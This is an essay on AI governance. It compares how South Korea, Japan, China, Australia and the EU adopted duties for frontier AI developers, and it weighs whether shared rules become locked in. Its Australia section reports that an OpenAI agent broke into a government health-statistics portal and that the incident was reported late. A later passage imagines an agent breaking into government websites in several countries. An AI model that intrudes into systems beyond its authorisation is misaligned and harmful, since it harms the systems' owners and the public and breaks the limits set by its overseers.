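The duties that apply above the threshold probably have a wider origin. The sequence of identifying, assessing and reducing risks also appears in the Seoul commitments, the 2023 Hiroshima code and many ordinary risk-management manuals. CCIA opposed the threshold but conceded that the duties were "in line with voluntary practices adopted by industry". This is useful evidence because a lobby group fighting a regulation has little reason to make it sound normal.

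A common source is therefore the best explanation for the duties, but this is less certain than for the figure because nobody has published an account of who drafted them. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the whole act as a mixture of the European model, which emphasises rights, and the American model, which emphasises industry, slightly favouring industry.

### How Western the template is

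Japan can't have copied its main commitments from either of the template's two sources. The G7 published the Hiroshima code under Japan's presidency in October 2023, seven months before the Seoul commitments and 21 months before the EU Code. The Hiroshima code may even have influenced the EU Code, because the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice.

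Although Japan chaired the Hiroshima process, it did not necessarily supply the ideas. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, information sharing, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI output. They also promised to use AI to help solve society's greatest problems. The Hiroshima code contains a version of this last promise, which is an odd one to find in a safety document. The White House said it had consulted about twenty governments on the commitments, including those of Japan and South Korea, and that it wanted the commitments to support Japan's work in the G7. So much consultation makes it hard to tell who borrowed ideas from whom.

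The best explanation for Japan's similarities to the template is a common source, the Hiroshima code, which Japan helped to write. The evidence is strong for the government's December 2025 guideline, which cites the code. The AI Promotion Act itself has very little in common with the template.

South Korea's influence on the Seoul commitments is less clear than Japan's on the Hiroshima code. South Korea co-hosted the summit, but capability thresholds, the most distinctive idea in the text, predate it. Anthropic published the first safety framework built around them in September 2023, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. South Korea helped turn an existing company practice from California into an international promise.

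The label "Western" therefore fits the template's capability thresholds and promise to halt, which came from an American company and spread with British help, but not its risk assessment, testing and reporting. Before the Seoul summit, Japan had led the negotiations on an international code containing all three.

Japan and South Korea have adopted the parts with the more international history and left the others, including thresholds and a duty to halt, out of their laws. A simple explanation is that thresholds and a duty to halt are the parts most likely to stop a company from selling a finished model. Governments may also more readily accept rules they helped to write, but that wouldn't explain why the EU left the same two parts out of its statute, since it can't have found them foreign in the same way.

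### What China signed

Governments issued joint statements at each of the first three AI summits. At Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate statements, and the ministers' statement was the one that dealt with risk thresholds.

| Statement | South Korea | Japan | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
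| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

In the Bletchley declaration, China agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The text focused on cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and contained no request to set limits. China joined neither the Seoul ministerial statement nor the leaders' declaration, but the leaders' declaration came from a session in which China didn't take part, so its absence there is weak evidence of a refusal. The Paris statement was mainly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable.

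China signed the statements that described problems or general aims but not the one about thresholds. Three summits are too few to show that this is a policy, and it is unclear whether China objected to thresholds or to joining a statement backed mostly by the United States and its partners. The Paris statement shows that the countries behind the template don't always agree with each other.

The timing suggests that China took its list of catastrophic risks from an international discussion in which its own experts took part. TC260's draft standard of February 2024 came three months after the Bletchley summit and mentioned weapons, malware and self-copying models. Self-copying is a fairly specific worry, and the Hiroshima code had mentioned it four months before the draft. Chinese researchers could have identified these dangers independently, but the close match and short interval make a common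 source more likely.

Separate invention best explains China's testing and registration procedures, which extended its existing controls on online services to a new product. The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the Hiroshima code, the US executive order, the Bletchley summit and Anthropic's first framework, so China can't have copied the practice of assessing models before release from the frontier safety template.

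Chinese commentators emphasise foreign models more than this history supports. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor, as saying that version 2.0 of the framework brought Chinese measures closer to international practice. Hong's example was labelling, which the United States and the EU also favour. The similarity is real, but China had required labels on deepfakes since January 2023, a year and a half before the EU AI Act entered into force.

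Jiang doesn't say that Hong helped write the framework, and a state newspaper writing about China's "openness" has a reason to stress agreement with other countries. Hong also claimed originality for the framework by calling it a "China solution". Jiang also quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Neither Hong nor Wang credits a foreign safety framework or the Seoul commitments, and Wang presents keeping AI under human control as a change in China's own thinking about governance.

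### Industrial policy and trade pressure

Domestic interests could have pushed all three governments away from the template, and South Korea's record is detailed enough to see what those interests changed. The country's national AI action plan of February 2026 aims to make it one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan's twelve areas of work include securing AI models and reforming AI regulation. ITIF puts the government's 2026 AI budget at 10.1 trillion won, about three times the 2025 figure.

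American companies wanted changes too. CCIA argued that the compute threshold would apply mostly to American developers and not to their South Korean and Chinese competitors. It gave DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a capable model that the threshold would not cover. It warned that this uneven effect could conflict with South Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under its free trade agreement with the United States. Mok adds that the two countries were still negotiating over tariffs when the act took effect.

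California applies the same 10^26 threshold to the same companies, which weakens the trade argument. The threat of a trade complaint gave the ministry a possible reason to choose that figure, because a threshold taken from American practice is easier to defend to American officials than the EU's stricter one. The ministry hasn't said that it reasoned this way. Still, trade pressure can make rules more alike, since companies that operate everywhere would rather meet one standard than several.

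The ministry's responses to the lobbying were mixed:

- CCIA asked it to drop compute as a criterion. It kept the threshold.
- CCIA asked for a pause in enforcement of at least six months and preferably a year. The ministry announced a grace period on fines of at least a year.
- In September 2025 the full set of three conditions for a qualifying system appeared only in guidelines. CCIA asked the ministry to put them in the decree, and the final decree contains three.
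- CCIA wanted fine-tuned versions of large models exempted. The draft notification of August 2026 still counted fine-tuning towards the total.

CCIA was only one source of the pressure for these concessions. South Korean businesses were making similar complaints. The day after Trump signed three orders to speed up American AI, Financial News' *While the U.S. Loosens AI Regulations, South Korea Remains Shackled* (2025) called for fines to be suspended. Mok cites a survey in which 98% of 101 South Korean AI startups had no system for complying with the act. President Lee Jae-myung urged lawmakers to listen to the industry's concerns.

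Together, these pressures weakened the South Korean rules but did not change their design. The duties remained, but companies got more time before they could be fined. The decree gave legal force to the risk condition, which may be what excludes today's largest models. This fits the view that safety wording spreads between countries more easily than legal force does.

### After the American export controls

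In June 2026 the United States gave South Korea a stronger reason to follow its own course. ZDNet Korea's *美, 프론티어 AI에 안보 고삐* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department demanded limits on access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic said it couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended the service for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days.

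The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank, responded in July with three proposals. It first proposed a national risk assessment for frontier models based on their cyber capabilities, whereas the AI Basic Act uses a compute threshold. It also proposed that the National Intelligence Service lead the government's work on AI security, and that South Korea's plans for AI independence cover continued access to foreign models as well as developing its own. INSS is affiliated with the National Intelligence Service, so it has an interest in the second proposal.

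A test of cyber capabilities would bring South Korea closer to the template in one way, because it would measure what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. However, the state would run the test, and INSS did not propose that developers set their own limits or promise to stop at them. In the same paper, INSS discussed an American precedent, an order Trump had signed on 2 June that provided for voluntary reviews of frontier models before release and classified tests led by the National Security Agency. If South Korea adopted the proposal, it would follow a newer American approach instead of an older one.

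South Korean officials can't test American models that the US government has told developers to withhold, and those are the models they would most want to test.

However, Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the presidential AI strategy council, said at a press conference that export controls could return at any time and that South Korea must keep the ability to build frontier models itself (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The government already had a project to develop national foundation models, but critics doubted whether these models could compete with the best foreign ones. Ha wanted to review the project and left open whether a new one should replace it.

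His plan could affect Article 32 more than the INSS proposals would. The companies likely to reach 10^26 FLOP have so far been foreign, so South Korea could adopt an American threshold with almost no burden on its own industry. If the national project succeeds, the science ministry may have to apply that threshold to a government-funded model.

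## Whether the similarities make the template hard to change

South Korea took its figure of 10^26 FLOP from American practice, and a government that borrows a figure may find it awkward to drop alone. The lock-in argument extends this worry to the whole frontier safety template. It has five steps:

1. More governments write the same duties for frontier developers into law.
2. Developers that sell in all of those markets build one compliance process, and auditors, testers and regulators learn to work with it.
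3. Someone discovers a fault in the shared design.
4. A government that corrects the fault alone then has rules that differ from everyone else's. Developers face extra costs there and push back.
5. Each government waits for the others to move, so the faulty rule stays.

If the design is good, the first two steps are welcome because they save developers money and help governments understand each other's reports, but problems begin at the third step.

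The compute trigger has a known fault. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up many of the teacher's abilities with far less computation. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, notes that under the European Commission's guidelines the teacher's computation doesn't count towards the student's total. A student trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the European threshold even if its teacher had used 3 × 10^26. The Commission can still designate such a model individually. South Korea has no equivalent power, because a system must meet all three of the conditions in its rules. Article 32 therefore wouldn't apply to the student unless the ministry decided to count the teacher's computation too.

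Siegmann and Anderljung made the first half of the lock-in argument in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the AI Act was still a draft. They expected EU rules to spread in two ways, together known as the Brussels effect. Companies might follow the rules outside Europe for their own convenience, and other governments might pass similar laws. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the EU could offer the first influential account of what trustworthy AI means in practice, which would make the quality of its rules "a matter of global importance".

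### How far the duties have spread

The Asian evidence supports the first step only in part. South Korea has put some of the template into binding law and Japan almost none, while China applies similar procedures to other dangers. Elsewhere, CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few countries had imitated the AI Act. Peru had passed laws modelled on Europe's, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, concluded that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments share broad aims, try their own methods and learn from each other's results.

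Both judgements concern the whole AI Act, most of which covers uses of AI such as recruitment. The frontier duties could still spread separately. When the EU Code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers.

Australia is the newest sign of this. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate binding duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluations, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing safety and security frameworks, and adapting to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The government has not said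 which models the law would cover or when it would start. cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a bill.

This reversed the same government's decision in December 2025 to drop earlier plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and rely on existing laws, which IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported. Then, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that a review of the incident also recommended considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable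 steps to stop a model from doing harm, and that the government will accept all of the review's recommendations.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia "a first mover", much as South Korean officials had described their own law. Most of the duties he announced already exist in the EU or California. But a domestic incident prompted the plan, so the plan is weak evidence that Australia was trying to align itself with the EU.

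Australia's announced list, like Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 32 of South Korea's act, contains no limits set in advance and no duty to halt. Such limits might still be introduced indirectly, because the list uses the EU Code's term "safety and security framework", and the Code requires such a framework to contain risk tiers. If Australian drafters use the term without the Code's definition, another government will have made the template law without its strictest parts, and lock-in would then preserve that weaker version.

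### How each instrument changes

A rule seems unlikely to lock anyone into the template if officials can rewrite it in a few weeks. The Asian instruments are fairly easy to revise, and governments have revised most of them often.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Record so far | Result for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Amended in December 2025, before it took effect | No apparent change to their duties |
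| South Korea's enforcement decree | The government | Revised in July 2026, after six months | Compute threshold unchanged |
| Japan's Basic Plan | Cabinet | Replaced after less than seven months | More state evaluations, no new duties |
| China's Safety Governance Framework | TC260, the standards committee | A new version every September since 2024 | More detailed advice |
| The AI Act's compute threshold | European Commission | Still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026 | None |

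The South Korean decree shows how quickly a government can change a binding rule. Shin & Kim record that the science ministry published a draft revision on 21 May 2026, took comments until 19 June and planned to bring the revision into force on 21 July, after legal review and cabinet approval. The government used this revision mainly to promote AI, but it could presumably change the 10^26 threshold in about the same two months.

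Japan's cabinet treats frequent revision as a principle. Its second Basic Plan says the situation had "once again changed significantly" within six months, mainly because of AI agents, and calls for policy in the spirit of a "perpetual beta", a product that is never finished. In China, the annual versions also have a political use, according to Geopolitechs, because they let the Cyberspace Administration stay influential without issuing new binding rules.

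The Japanese and Chinese records are weaker evidence against lock-in than they look, because the documents that change most often are not binding. Few companies have rebuilt their operations around a Japanese plan or a Chinese advisory framework, so few have a reason to resist the next version. The South Korean decree is the only Asian instrument in the table that is both binding and quick to change, and the government has not changed its frontier provisions. Officials may simply have had nothing to learn from yet, since they believed in January that no model qualified.

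Frequent revision could also be a way of following the template as it changes. The reasons for each revision help to show whether a country is doing that or acting independently. Japan's second plan and the third Chinese framework both responded to what recent models had done, and neither government waited for the EU or the US to change a rule. South Korea is closer to following the template, since it borrowed its threshold and has said that its grace period on fines may depend on international standards. Japan's guidelines must also reflect international norms, so it is tied to other countries in that respect.

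A quick procedure therefore removes the legal obstacle to correcting a rule, but companies may still object on commercial grounds. The South Korean government could lower its threshold by autumn if it started in summer. It would then have to justify to American companies a threshold that no American state uses, and those companies have already raised trade objections to the current one.

### One model in Seoul, Tokyo and Brussels

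The second step of the argument concerns companies, and Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about it.

Christoph argued in April 2026 that the Brussels effect may not work for AI as it did for privacy. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. This adds little cost because building the model was the expensive part.

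Iradukunda had argued the opposite about the EU Code in October 2025, saying that companies that sign it would apply it worldwide because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would cost too much. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had described an early form of this idea, in which foundation model developers meet some EU requirements by default so that products built on their models comply.

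The two disagree less about frontier models than about AI in general. Christoph treats frontier models as an exception and accepts that safeguards may eventually require changes to the model. However, Christoph thinks EU requirements will shape practice only if the EU specifies them early enough.

Suppose a developer trains a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, signs the EU Code and sells the model in Seoul, Tokyo and Brussels. The steps it takes under the Code would have quite different effects in Seoul and Tokyo.

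| Step under the EU Code | What it changes | Effect in Seoul and Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | What the developer knows | The results apply there too, but the Code gives neither government a right to see them |
| Remove hazardous training data or train the model to refuse | The model | The same protection, unless the developer runs separate versions |
| Filter requests and check users | The service around the model | Can differ by country |
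| Protect the weights from theft | The developer's security | Largely the same protection |
| Send reports to the AI Office | Paperwork | None |
| Hold the model back | The launch | None, if the developer launches in Asia anyway |

Iradukunda's argument holds for the second row if separate versions are expensive. The developer could fine-tune a copy of its model for Europe instead of training a second one, but it would have to test each version and have enough servers to meet each version's peak demand. Slaughter and May report that serving different models by region is often "prohibitively compute-intensive", and that companies may apply some European requirements globally. They give Anthropic as an example, apparently referring to its new technique for marking AI-written text, which slightly changes which words the model chooses. The technique angered users who had no interest in European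 law.

The labelling example supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a developer would give up a valuable ability worldwide because of a biological risk tier. The same briefing predicts that some companies will delay features, or whole products, in Europe. A developer that delayed a dangerous model there would comply with the Code while still selling the model in South Korea and Japan.

Christoph's argument fits incident reporting better. OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which requires serious incidents to be reported within days, but the Code gave Australia no right to a prompt report, and Australia waited about three months. Exporters also face rules that differ by region. In November 2026 the ZDNet Korea journalist 김 advised companies that supply models abroad to check each region's criteria, because the EU considers a model's capabilities and impact, while some American states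 also consider the developer's size.

This division is partly reassuring about lock-in. A developer can change the safeguards that travel with the model when it trains the next one, without asking several governments to amend their laws. Paperwork is more likely to become fixed, but in different forms in different countries. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph warns that companies without official guidance build interim compliance systems on their own reading of the rules, and that these become expensive to unify later. Iradukunda adds that the AI Office lacks the staff for its task, so developers may end up leading the Code's implementation. The companies' interpretation of the template, including any misreadings that suit them, might then become hard to change.

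Schwab and colleagues also suggest that the European and South Korean compute thresholds may be incompatible for a company that works in both markets. That seems too strong, because a developer above both thresholds can satisfy both sets of rules by meeting the stricter requirement each time, such as the shorter reporting deadline. A conflict would arise if one government demanded test details that another treated as a state secret.

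### Whether these countries can shape frontier models at all

Lock-in would be a smaller worry if countries without frontier developers had no influence over frontier models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht comes close to saying they have none. He accepts that conditions for entering a large market can regulate development in practice, because companies can't feasibly build wholly separate products for each market. But he doubts that anyone will enforce conditions that developers find too burdensome, because those developers can ask the US government for help and use their own economic weight.

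Leicht also thinks the best time for rules of this kind has passed. He argues that they work best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials then have time to build compliance systems and habits that protect the law from later opposition. The GDPR had that time, but AI is now so prominent that opposition forms before those systems and habits are in place.

If he is right, the second step of the lock-in argument fails for any rule that would cost developers much. Rules that cost little could still become entrenched, because no company would bother to fight them. South Korea's experience fits this. After industry complained, the ministry granted a grace period on fines that were already tiny, but kept a threshold that it said no model met. He also questions whether the European transparency duties add much to California's, and that doubt is stronger for Article 32, which doesn't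 require developers to publish anything.

Australia's plan is a partial answer to him. The country has no frontier developer of its own, and its government proposed binding duties because AI was a prominent political issue. But the plan still has to be enforced. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers would come from.

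Leicht argues that such countries should focus on defences against misuse, and Japan's second plan already does much of this by using frontier models to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. His argument applies much less to China, which has frontier developers and can refuse to register their public services. It could also come to apply less to South Korea if the country's national project produces a model near the frontier.

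### What different rules are good for

A shared design can leave the same gaps everywhere it is adopted. Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared Californian and EU incident rules and found three gaps. The rules do not require anyone to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, do not require anyone to report near misses, and do not escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues, who cite this comparison, found the same gaps across the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

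Some governments depart from the common pattern in ways that could fill such gaps. South Korea's financial regulator asks for reports of incidents that may occur, and India favours reporting without penalties. The Australian review recommended exploring legal protection for people who report near misses, according to Piper Alderman. If one of these approaches brought in many more useful reports, other governments could copy it.

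Such comparisons need results, and few exist so far. South Korea applies Article 32 to no model, so there is no evidence from there on whether 10^26 FLOP is a better threshold than 10^25. China's state-linked testers publish most of their findings without naming the models. Catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to serve as the measure, so governments would have to compare earlier signs, such as how many dangerous abilities developers found before release.

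Countries' experiments with different AI rules aren't isolated from each other either. A country that sets a bad tax rate mostly harms itself, but a gap in one country's frontier AI rules can harm people in every country. If the Commission took a downloadable model off the European market because it could help someone make a pathogen, people in Seoul and Tokyo could still download it legally, and a pathogen made there could spread to Europe.

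Differences in reporting also make joint action harder. Suppose an agent breaks into government websites in three countries in one week. One government receives a report within a day, another within a month and the third none at all, and the reports describe the event in different terms, so nobody sees that it was one campaign. Schwab and colleagues take a partial remedy from Iradukunda, in which countries keep incident databases that use the EU Code's categories of harm and share them with the AI Office, which can investigate a model and restrict it. They warn that the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda. Still, a format for incident reports is much easier to replace than a statute, and governments could agree on one while still disagreeing about thresholds.

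Regulators can also correct a common design if someone collects evidence of its failures. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* recommends copying aviation and medicine, where regulators use accident databases to adjust their tests. According to the article, frontier AI has no such system yet. Without one, more uniform rules would save companies money but also spread any error more widely.

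### What would count as lock-in

The clearest proof of lock-in would be a case where a government found its own rule faulty, had a better one available and kept the old one to stay aligned with others. All three conditions are necessary. A government may also keep a poor rule because it has no replacement, is busy or knows that industry likes the rule, and none of these is the kind of lock-in that worries reformers.

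The EU's compute threshold meets only the first condition. Slaughter and May note that the Commission has called computation "an imperfect proxy", and the Commission can itself change the figure. But experts haven't agreed on a measure to replace computation, and the Commission hasn't said it is keeping the threshold to align with other countries.

South Korea could provide a better test, because the ministry's study group may consider whether computation is still the right measure. If the group recommends a test of cyber capabilities, as the Institute for National Security Strategy has proposed, but the ministry keeps the 10^26 threshold because California uses it, that would be the first clear case of lock-in. If the ministry instead adopted the new test and developers complied, the fourth step of the argument would look much weaker. In a middle case, California would change its threshold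 and South Korea would follow a few months later, so the fault would be corrected, but only after California had acted.

Australia also has to choose a threshold, and its drafters already know about distillation. If their bill copies the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold without a way to cover dangerous student models that fall below it, the bill will repeat a known flaw.
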